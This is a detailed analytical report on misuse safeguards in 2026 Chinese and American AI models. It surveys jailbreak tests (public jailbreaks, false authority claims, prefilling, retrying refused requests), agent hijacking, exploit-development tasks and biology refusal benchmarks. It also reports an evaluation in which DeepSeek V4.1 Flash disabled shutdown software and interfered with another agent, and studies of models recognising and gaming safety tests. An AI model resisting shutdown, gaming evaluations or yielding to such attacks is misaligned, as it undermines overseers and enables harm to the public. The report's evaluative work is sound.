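Although both models are open-weight and made by DeepSeek, one was nearly five times as easy to jailbreak as the other. On plain requests, the violation rate was 0.3% for V3.2 and 11.7% for V3.2-Speciale, a variant built for difficult reasoning problems. The ordinary V3.2 also did better than an American closed model. The requests and attacks differed from CAISI's, so these figures can't be used to measure how much DeepSeek had improved since R1-0528.

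Training is the most likely explanation for most of these differences. Hartford fiercely attacks the evaluation in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, but also says that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak because the company spent less on safety training. This explanation fits the results Huawei reports for DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 it produced with Zhejiang University. According to Ticong, Huawei says the model blocks nearly all common threats and resists jailbreaks better. If Huawei is right, outsiders could fix much of R1's weakness, and it would still be a Chinese model with open weights.

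However, none of these tests measured how much effort each developer put into safety, and gpt-oss is only one model family. Eric Hartford, who makes "uncensored" models such as Dolphin, also calls the larger gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak". He gives no test results, but his remark is compatible with CAISI's finding, because a model can resist a standard public jailbreak and still fail against someone with his experience of getting around refusals.

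### The dispute over the evaluation

Hartford's main charge is that the evaluation is a political "hit piece" meant to protect American companies. The evaluation's origins give this charge some support. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and assess the state of international competition in AI. In the official announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

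Lutnick's remarks give good reason to distrust the announcement's conclusions about national strategy, but less reason to doubt the jailbreak figures, because testers with very different interests got similar results for DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek itself found R1 easy to jailbreak without a filter. Hartford also lists the jailbreak finding among the things the evaluation really demonstrated.

CAISI has also found weaknesses in American products. OpenAI credits it with discovering two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI got past OpenAI's protections by combining these vulnerabilities with agent hijacking. It did this work with OpenAI's cooperation, but it published DeepSeek's results alongside a US cabinet secretary's criticism of foreign AI.

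Political pressure on CAISI has continued since then. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had no permanent leader. The AI researcher Collin Burns had lost the job in April after four days, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer. These events make it harder to assume that CAISI is independent, but they came after the DeepSeek evaluation and are not evidence that anyone altered its results.

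#### Which models, and which benchmarks

Hartford also says that CAISI failed to compare DeepSeek with other open models. CAISI did test one, gpt-oss, but he is right that Llama and Mistral were missing. Hansen, a reporter for *MeriTalk*, points out that xAI's Grok was missing too. All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so CAISI's results support the claim that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak than those two companies' models, but not NIST's broader wording, "than U.S. models". The results for Llama-4-Maverick and Gemini-2.5-Flash in *ForesightSafety Bench* suggest that a wider American sample would have narrowed the gap.

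His complaint about private benchmarks is also fair, since outsiders cannot rerun a test without its questions. The usual defence of keeping questions private is that developers could train their models on published ones and raise their scores without making the models any safer. Cisco and others tested R1 on public benchmarks, and their results provide a partial check on the jailbreak finding, but the hijacking figures have less outside support.

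#### Bare weights and filtered services

Another objection is that CAISI compared bare DeepSeek weights with American services that may include filters. When *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sent models harmful requests without any jailbreak, the services blocked most of the biological ones before the model generated an answer. DeepSeek's own filter had also stopped nearly all of R1's unsafe replies to jailbreaks. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence of what a user of DeepSeek's website would have encountered.

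Gpt-oss has no built-in service filter either, so the comparison with it largely avoids this objection. CAISI's setup is also realistic for the most worrying users, who can run the weights themselves and have no reason to add a filter. But Hartford advises companies that build products on DeepSeek to add a guard model, a separate model that screens both requests and replies, and those that do should see far fewer successful jailbreaks than CAISI did.

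Many people run modified versions of DeepSeek's models instead of the original weights or DeepSeek's own service. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI noted that, by some measures, modified Chinese models on public repositories outnumber the contributions of the major American providers combined. The people who modified the models may have strengthened or removed the refusals, so R1-0528's score cannot be assumed to apply to every version.

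Hartford also accuses NIST of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to servers in China, and a downloaded model, which does not. In its announcement, NIST does warn of risks to developers, consumers and national security without separating them by how people access the model. To show that the weights are harmless, Hartford invites readers to run them locally and watch the network traffic to confirm that nothing leaves the machine. The evaluation did not find spyware, and this test is a good answer to anyone who thinks it did, but it does not address the hijacking result. Once a user lets a local model read email and send messages, a planted instruction can make it send data out, and the attacker needs no connection to DeepSeek or China.

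#### Censorship and cost

The same announcement also covers political bias and price. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Ticong adds that in one set of questions, V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its English replies and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Hartford replies that a model trained on Chinese data under Chinese censorship law will naturally reflect Chinese views, and that CAISI did not test American models for American bias.

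The dispute about bias has no direct bearing on misuse. In late 2025, CAISI described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. R1-0528 was also the DeepSeek model that best resisted jailbreaks and hijacking, yet it still answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. Whatever made it avoid politically sensitive subjects gave it little protection against requests for help with crime.

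The cost finding is even less relevant to whether a criminal can get help from a model, though it may matter to a company choosing a supplier. NIST found that one American model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Hartford objects that NIST gave no method for a claim about cost per token, the unit of text by which providers charge. But CAISI was comparing the total cost of reaching a similar level of performance, and a model with cheap tokens can cost more overall if it needs more of them. NIST put the result under the heading "Shortcomings and Risks", which made it easier for critics to dismiss the security findings as salesmanship.

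CAISI still covered censorship when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, but its assessment of GLM-5.2 the following July had sections on capability, agent security and safeguards, and none on censorship. Leaving censorship out makes the safeguard results easier to judge on their own. Khanna saw the omission as a failure, and in his letter he asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing on Chinese propaganda and censorship.

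## Malicious wording and dangerous tasks: tests of the 2026 models

The leading Chinese models of 2026 refuse plainly malicious requests far more reliably than R1 did. But a jailbreak may still get around those refusals, and a model may still carry out a dangerous task if the wording doesn't reveal bad intent. In one group's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October, refused almost every plain request but answered almost every one under a jailbreak. GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks fairly well, but it never refused when CAISI set it to develop exploits (code that attacks a program through a flaw in it).

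The publisher in the earlier example would have the same problem. Its model may refuse to help a reader spoil a detective novel for his brother, and it may even resist the role-play with the librarian. But a proofreader may ask it to check the last chapter for contradictions, and it can't do that without naming the murderer. The request isn't hostile, and most people who make it really are proofreaders.

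### Plain requests

In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, V4 Pro blocked all direct requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Half a year later, in another FAR.AI study, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) got compliant answers to only 0.3% of direct requests. In DeepSeek's own earlier tests of R1 without a filter, 25% of the replies to plain questions were unsafe. These figures cannot measure the improvement exactly because the questions were different.

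V4 Pro's perfect score also depends on what FAR.AI asked. The cloud provider Ubicloud ran several public benchmarks on Claude and three open-weight models, including V4 Pro. Claude, Nemotron 3 Ultra and a Kimi model each refused 96% to 99% of the requests in HarmBench, the benchmark that Cisco had used on R1, while V4 Pro refused a smaller share.

The same three models also resisted every stored jailbreak prompt that Ubicloud took from another public benchmark, JailbreakBench. A good score on these old prompts is weak evidence that a model will resist new attacks, as with the well-known jailbreak in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation. Ubicloud points out that a buyer who saw only these results would think the leading open-weight models about as safe as the best closed one.

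Some tests measure only whether a model refuses a direct request. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 leading models. Its list of ways to misuse AI for terrorism has 152 entries, and this run covered 26 sub-categories. Each test was a single question and answer, with no jailbreak or second try. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* calls this close to the easiest test a model could face, and notes that an ordinary user starts pressing within minutes of a refusal. Such tests are useful because some people who ask on impulse will give up after one refusal, but they don't show what a persistent user can get.

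### The same models under attack

FAR.AI then tried three types of attack on V4 Pro. It estimates that none needs much skill, and it recorded how long each would take an attacker.

| Attack on V4 Pro | Attacker's time | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak, written for DeepSeek V3.2 | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilling (the user supplies the start of the reply) | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

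No subject area fell below 98%. The sample was probably much larger than Cisco's fifty requests. If 99.6% is a simple share of all replies, FAR.AI must have graded at least 223 replies for that attack, because one failure among fewer replies would round to 99.5% or lower.

The public jailbreak is the most damaging result for DeepSeek. Someone had shared it on social media for V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro. DeepSeek could have trained the new model to resist it or blocked the wording on its own servers, but it either tried neither or failed. The same text also works for many different requests, so a user who finds it does not need to learn how jailbreaks work.

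FAR.AI ran all its attacks through DeepSeek's official API, whereas CAISI always ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. FAR.AI's result therefore cannot be explained by testers removing safeguards that ordinary customers would have met. In tests DeepSeek published in *Nature*, its filter stopped nearly all of R1's unsafe replies to jailbreaks. Either a similar filter was running on the API in May 2026 and failed against FAR.AI's attacks, or DeepSeek was selling access to V4 Pro without a protection it had recommended to others.

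FAR.AI's figures are for the April release of V4 Pro and not for the safer August update that Concordia AI tested.

A jailbreak can also make a model less useful, because the model has to handle a long, strange prompt as well as the question. Under attack, however, V4 Pro kept nearly all of its usual ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, and FAR.AI describes its harmful replies as highly detailed. These results show that a jailbroken V4 Pro can still give coherent answers, though they do not establish that any particular harmful answer was correct.

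Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in much the same way. With prefilling, Struppek and colleagues got harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, using the same short text each time. Prefilling works only where the interface lets a user write the opening of the model's reply. A company that hosts the model can switch this feature off, but nobody can switch it off for someone running the weights at home.

#### GLM-5.2 and the limits of 30 requests

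GLM-5.2 did better, complying with only a low percentage of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, whether CAISI asked plainly or used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak tended to make the answers less detailed, so an attacker who used it could end up worse off than one who asked plainly.

Picking the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model is a demanding test, but it can exaggerate a model's weakness when there are few requests. Suppose each of the 30 jailbreaks works 10% of the time. On 30 requests, a typical jailbreak would succeed three times, but the best of the 30 would probably succeed about seven times, or 23%, by luck. This example treats the jailbreaks as independent, which they are not. For its hijacking tests, CAISI avoided the problem by choosing the attacks on one set of scenarios and measuring them on another. CAISI does not mention such a split in its description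 of the jailbreak test. If there was none, GLM-5.2's low score is more impressive.

Thirty requests are enough to distinguish a model that usually refuses from one that usually complies, such as R1-0528 with its 94% compliance rate, but too few for fine comparisons. If a model answers three of 30, its true rate for requests like these could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. If one model answers none, another must answer at least six for the difference to be unlikely to be chance. The requests also cover several activities, so there can only be a handful on each.

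CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals with only public jailbreaks, which leaves a larger uncertainty. It had software that develops new attacks for each model, but used it for hijacking. A public jailbreak defeated V4 Pro completely, so GLM-5.2's result is a real difference. Still, someone who designs an attack specifically for GLM-5.2 might do much better than CAISI's best of 30. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can also try to remove the refusals.

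#### Mindgard and Moonshot

In July 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, jailbroke two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Vallance (2026) reported for the BBC, in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, that the models told Mindgard's researchers how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said a jailbroken Kimi also made suggestions on other harmful subjects without being asked.

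Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later. Mindgard says that Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked the company for comment in September (bdnews24, *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits*, 2026). Moonshot then began an internal review and told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny. It also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing.

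Moonshot's reply does not contradict Mindgard's finding, because a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply when jailbroken. FAR.AI measured that combination in K3.1 Pro two months later. To answer the criticism, Moonshot would have had to measure refusals under attack.

Mindgard's finding shows that the jailbreak could work, but the news reports give no success rate and no comparison with other developers' models. Vallance describes jailbreaks as complex and says they can take a lot of time and determination. FAR.AI needed only 15 minutes for V4 Pro, which suggests that they are sometimes easier than that. Mindgard also believed that a compromised K2.6 could let hackers run code on its computing infrastructure and reach the internet from there. That would be a security problem for the operator, separate from the advice the model gives.

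#### How closed models compare

Closed models can be jailbroken too. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase between two models in the effort experts needed for a jailbreak, but AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

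The safeguards of the newest closed models appear harder to defeat. The security company Gray Swan tests 54 models with jailbreaks that ask for help with chemical weapons. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. Gray Swan and FAR.AI used different attacks, so comparing these rates with K3.1 Pro's 99.4% can't show how many times safer the closed models are. FAR.AI needed little time and no special skill to defeat V4 Pro's safeguards, and attackers generally need more of both for the best closed models.

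### Dangerous tasks in neutral words

CAISI's 30 cyber requests are openly malicious, but real attackers have no reason to announce their purpose. For a more realistic test, CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model receives a version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. This version has a known flaw, and the model also receives the patch that fixes it. Working as an agent, the model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can.

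Defenders do this work to find out how serious a flaw is and how urgently to install the patch, while attackers do it because many computers stay unpatched for weeks. The task looks the same in both cases, so a model that sees only the text can't tell who is asking.

GLM-5.2 never refused to help with exploit development, although it turned down most of the malicious requests, even under a jailbreak. CAISI allowed up to 300 messages per task and counted how many the model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, so GLM-5.2 had many chances to refuse. CAISI infers that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive cyber work when the framing is not overtly malicious.

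Ten tasks are enough to support that conclusion, because a model that refused half of all such tasks would get through ten without a refusal only about once in a thousand tries. GLM-5.2 might still refuse some tasks, since with no refusals in ten, its true refusal rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. All ten tasks also concern flaws in one piece of software, so they don't show how the model would respond to neutrally worded requests about other subjects, such as ransomware or power stations.

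In this test, too, the American models ran with their public filters on, including any specific to cyber requests, while GLM-5.2 ran as weights alone, without filters. When an American model stopped partway through a task, the cause may therefore have been a filter on the developer's server rather than the model's training.

It is hard to separate a filter's effect from the model's own behavior. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service, with the provider's filter active, to a third party's copy of the official weights without one. This is the right comparison, but the model's step-by-step reasoning was on in Moonshot's version and off in the other, so a difference between the two could come from the reasoning as well as from the filter.

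#### Kimi K3 and V4 Pro

Kimi K3 behaved like GLM-5.2. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The two institutes tested it on all 41 ExploitBench tasks and on a simulated company network, which it took over completely in one of ten attempts. They first published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so they probably used a hosted copy for at least part of the evaluation. If so, any safeguards the host had did not stop the work either.

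*K2-Horizon* had found that K3, also working as an agent, fully refused about 70% of openly malicious requests. The framing probably explains the difference, since K3 evidently had some refusal training that the institutes' tasks did not trigger. A simulated network may also look like an exercise, and security students routinely attack such networks. It is debatable whether K3 should have refused at all, because a model that refused every such task would be of little use to people who defend real networks.

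UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 Pro occasionally refused short cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without seeing its source code). AISI got past these refusals by trying again a few times, with no jailbreak. It described its tests of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

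Retrying a refused request works for the same reason that repeated jailbreak attempts do. Even if V4 Pro refused a given task 80% of the time, five tries would get at least one answer about two times out of three. The user loses very little with each refusal, particularly because this model is so cheap to run. Only the operator of a hosted service could notice someone repeating a refused request and suspend the account. AISI was measuring skill and gives no refusal rate, so we can't tell from its remark how V4 Pro's refusal rate compares with GLM-5.2's.

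#### Leaving the skill out

Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for success. This measure does not depend on recognising bad intent. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. The failure rate was therefore twice as high with the measures, at 19% rather than 9.5%. K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so the measures slowed the growth in hacking skill but did not reverse it.

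The measure has one clear advantage over refusals, because a jailbreak can make a model willing to help but can't supply knowledge the model never acquired. When FAR.AI jailbroke K3.1 Pro in November, the cyber help it got came from a model somewhat less skilled at hacking than the one Moonshot could have released. The measure also makes the model less useful to honest users, such as cyber defenders.

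### What Chinese testers have found

Concordia AI publishes the most regular Chinese measurements of misuse safeguards. Its monitoring platform tracks models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of human control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, showed that the risk ratings of the DeepSeek and Qwen families had risen and then fallen, and that only the Claude and GPT families had kept safeguard scores above 80.

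In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that misuse safeguards were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Other testers in 2026 also found better refusals. On 12 August, the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Both reports can be true because overall risk can rise while refusals improve, if models gain dangerous skills faster than developers add protection. Some of the increase may also come from a change in how Concordia AI measures risk, since it launched a new version of its platform on 19 July. The August increase is therefore not evidence that Chinese models had begun to refuse less.

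CAICT has tested more Chinese models, but its results are less informative about misuse. In July 2025 it rated two DeepSeek models, nine from Qwen and four from Z.ai. According to ChinAI, it rated one as "controllable risk", three as low risk and nine as medium risk, which leaves two outside those categories. CAICT didn't add misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark until February 2026, when it released a second version that also covers deception and loss of control, as AI Safety in China reports. A "medium risk" rating from 2025 therefore doesn't show whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

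#### Why Fangcun's test is about something else

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public API. Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model, when warned of imminent shutdown, disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

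Fangcun tested whether an agent exceeds its instructions, evades oversight or improperly influences people, which differs from what jailbreak tests measure, although headlines about "safety gaps" make the two easy to confuse. In most of Fangcun's testing the user is honest and the concern is that the model will disobey, whereas in a misuse test the concern is that it will obey a dangerous user. An agent that always did exactly what its user told it would do very well on the shutdown test but would also help any criminal who asked. The fall from 39% to 2% shows that V4.1 Flash follows a clear instruction to allow a shutdown, but the same obedience would be dangerous if a user told it to break into a network.

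A few of Fangcun's scenarios are closer to misuse. In one, the agent has access to potentially dangerous tools, and V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models. Even in these scenarios, Fangcun was studying what the agent does with the tools, whereas misuse only requires the agent to accept a malicious user's task.

### When a model recognises a test

Fangcun also warned that V4.1 Flash often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, had found the same tendency earlier in the year in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. It used fictional scenarios from Anthropic in which something threatens the model's goals or continued operation, and looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese models went from almost no awareness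 to near the American level within a few months. Claude 4.5 Opus, an American model, scored nearly 80%. V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

A refusal rate is useful only if the model responds to real users the way it responds to testers. Suppose a model recognises 60% of the requests in a benchmark as tests and refuses all of those, but refuses only half of the others. Its measured refusal rate will be 80%, but it will refuse a criminal whose requests never look like tests only 50% of the time. The 2026 models did best on blunt one-line requests with a stated criminal purpose, which are probably among the easiest to recognise as tests because real criminals seldom write that way.

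Awareness of being tested can also make a model more likely to help. A model that takes a simulated network for a training exercise may help because it sees no harm in it, but might refuse if the target looked real. This may explain some of the exploit work that GLM-5.2 and K3 did without objection. Neo Research's scenarios were about a model's own aims, not requests from malicious users, so they can't show how large either effect is for misuse.

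Refusals in a test are less certain to carry over to real use than harmful answers, because a real user may ask in a different way. A user can usually get the same harmful answer by sending the model exactly what the tester sent. Even if V4 Pro answered FAR.AI only because the jailbreak made the exchange look like a test, an attacker can use the same jailbreak and get the same answer. An attacker can also describe a real company's network as a training exercise, and a model running on the attacker's own computer can do little to check.

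## Biological weapons information: Anthropic's remark and the refusal benchmarks

In February 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, told the ChinaTalk podcast that a DeepSeek model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating information about biological weapons. He gave no figures, but researchers have since published tests whose methods outsiders can examine. The results support the narrower criticism that leading Chinese open-weight models of 2026 answer most hazardous biology questions when the wording doesn't reveal a bad purpose, though they refuse direct requests for help with weapons.

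### Amodei's remark

Anthropic runs national security tests on its competitors' models as well as its own. Amodei said the tests check whether a model can produce information about bioweapons that is not on Google or easy to find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested". He attributed this to the model's lack of blocks, so "worst" probably means that it refused least, and the result is weak evidence of the model's knowledge of bioweapons.

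He added that he didn't think the models available then were "literally dangerous in this way", but that they might become so later that year or the next, and he advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously. The remark was a warning about future models, and quoting only the first half makes it sound as if R1 could already help someone build a weapon.

Amodei did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, what the questions were, how the model scored or which other models had done better, so nobody outside Anthropic could check the result. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and in the same interview Amodei argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But he also volunteered that the model was not yet dangerous, which a rival who only wanted to do damage would be unlikely to do. Scale AI's later results for R1 on weapons prompts also support his remark. The remark is decent evidence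 that R1-era models refused very little, but it can't be used to estimate their refusal rate.

### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic's next account was milder. In a letter to the White House science office on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that R1 had answered "most" questions about biological weaponization, even when the malicious intent was clear, so R1 had apparently refused some. Anthropic also found no direct national security capability in DeepSeek's model, but described "concerning improvements" in the ability of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet to support parts of bioweapons development. By Anthropic's account, then, DeepSeek's model was less guarded than Anthropic's but had less worrying biological skills.

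In June, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark (2025), told a House committee that systems from companies like DeepSeek posed the same misuse risks as American ones but lacked the measures that reduce them. Three months later, in *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) gave results from Anthropic's test of 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization, all of which specialists had rated "concerning". He reported that R1-0528 refused four of them, while one Claude 4 model refused 13 and another refused 12.

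The difference is probably real. If the models were equally inclined to refuse, gaps this large would appear about 1.5% of the time for the first Claude model and 3% for the second. But in Clark's figures, the Claude models also failed to refuse about half the questions, which contradicts Representative Haley Stevens's suggestion to him that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark also wrote that DeepSeek's R1 models did not create materially new national security risks, and that R1-0528 was no better than the original R1 in Anthropic's biodefence tests.

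In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It said they did this to distil Claude into their own models, as DeepSeek had distilled R1 into smaller ones. Anthropic argued that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards" (quoted in CyberScoop, 2026) and warned that people could use such models to develop weapons (reported in Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026).

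This makes some sense. A company that copies Claude's answers to coding problems will pick up few of its refusals, and it can't copy the filters on Anthropic's servers at all. But a developer can still add its own refusal training after distillation. The accusation is about how the companies acquired their models' skills, so it doesn't show how those models respond to a question about a pathogen.

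### SecureBio's benchmark

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published a much larger test in July 2026. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed unanimous approval. SecureBio gives the full set only to developers and vetted researchers, but has published the method and some examples.

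The prompts fall into three sets:

| Subject | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that could help cause a catastrophe | 249 | Refuse practically everyone |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to dangerous subjects | 144 | Always answer |

SecureBio sent each prompt ten times to each of 52 models, as a single message with no jailbreak. Three language models then voted on whether each reply contained the substance of what the user had asked for. They counted a substantive answer with a warning as an answer, and a reply that gave only general background as a refusal.

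On the 398 prompts that models should refuse, the average refusal rate ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. No open-weight model reached 50%. The table below shows eight of the models. Its last column gives the number of prompts each model refused at least seven times out of ten, calculated from the paper's breakdown of a single subject area.

| Model | Developer's country | Average refusal rate | Prompts refused consistently, of 398 |
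|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | United States | 47.1% | 164 |
| GPT-oss-20B | United States | 37.1% | 129 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 33.4% | 114 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | China | 30–33% | 106 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Below 30% | 76 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | Below 30% | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | Below 30% | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 5.6% | 19 |

DeepSeek's consistent refusals rose from 19 with V3.1 to 76 with V4 Pro, but V4 Pro still answered 322 of the prompts. Some of those answers may be defensible, since 149 prompts concern research that a verified scientist could properly ask about. But even if V4 Pro answered all 149, it must also have answered at least 173 of the 249 prompts in the catastrophe set, or 69%.

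Some Western models also refused few of the prompts. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused fewer than V4 Pro did, the French company Mistral's models refused 9% to 10%, and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 models refused 9% to 12%. Even Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 28%. Anthropic did not accuse Meta, Mistral or Google of distilling Claude, so a model can evidently lack biological refusals without illicit distillation. Most of the models with low refusal rates were older, smaller or open-weight. Newer closed models often refused far more prompts than their predecessors, which suggests that their developers began to take biology more seriously.

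The catastrophe set includes 12 prompts from a subject area that SecureBio does not name. All the models in the table answered all 12. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model overall, answered six.

#### What the scores leave out

Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and that combining the answers of six models raised the total only to 388. Someone seeking answers would therefore have gained little by trying more models. The study did not score accuracy, so some of the answers may be wrong, and Marshall and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on access to information.

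SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* goes further and says that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are free to download. The refusal scores show that the open models are permissive. SecureBio bases its claim that they are capable on a separate estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months.

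Several AI companies also helped pay for BioTIER's development. The paper doesn't name them, but it says no funder had a role in the prompts, the analysis or the writing.

#### Filters and harmless questions

The gap in refusal rates between open and closed models depends partly on filters. When SecureBio tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026, it refused 45.5% of the prompts, and all the refusals came from the model itself. By 2 July, the rate had risen to 73.5%, and nearly all the refusals came from Google's service. The filter appears to have added 28 percentage points. Without it, Gemini's refusal rate was only 12 points higher than GLM-5.2's.

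A closed model's score can also fall without notice, unlike a score for downloaded weights. Between May and July, GPT-5.5's score fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's strictness also affected legitimate users. It answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. Most of the harmless prompts it failed on were closely related to dangerous subjects. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's new filter hardly affected its answers to harmless questions, so developers can probably refuse many more dangerous prompts than most do now before ordinary biologists notice.

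### GLM-5.2 in the American government's test

In July 2026, CAISI tested models on its own private set of sensitive biology questions, and its results were consistent with SecureBio's. GLM-5.2 answered fewer questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but it answered many more than the American models did, and in more detail. SecureBio also found GLM-5.2 stricter than V4 Pro and K2.6. The two organisations wrote their questions separately, so it is less likely that GLM-5.2 appears stricter than its Chinese competitors only because of one benchmark's questions.

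GLM-5.2 was moderately robust to public jailbreaks in biology, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. This is only slightly reassuring, because even without a jailbreak the model gave users more information than the American models would.

Like BioTIER, CAISI's test did not score accuracy. The American models' public filters may explain a good part of the gap if they had as large an effect as Google's had on Gemini.

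### Beam and the newer open models

The finding that no open-weight model refuses even half of the dangerous prompts lasted about four months. In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model, and ran BioTIER on it and 12 other open models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives these refusal rates:

| Model | Refusal rate on dangerous prompts |
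|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 77.1% |
| Beam | 64.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 61.3% |
| Each of the other ten | 35.9% or lower |

All eight Chinese models were in the last group, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max, which SecureBio had not tested. The newer Chinese releases had therefore not caught up with GPT-oss. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American model, was also in this group.

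Reflection AI tested its own product, which is a reason for caution, though it published a result in which a competitor came first. A bigger problem is that GPT-oss-120B scored 47.1% in SecureBio's run and 61.3% in Reflection AI's, although its weights had not changed. Reflection AI ran each prompt three times instead of ten and used different graders, including GPT-oss-120B itself. Self-grading does not fully explain the increase, since GLM-5.2 was also a grader and gained at most 2.5 points. If Beam's score is inflated by as much as GPT-oss-120B's, Beam would score only about 50% in a SecureBio run, while Muse Glimmer would still score about 63%.

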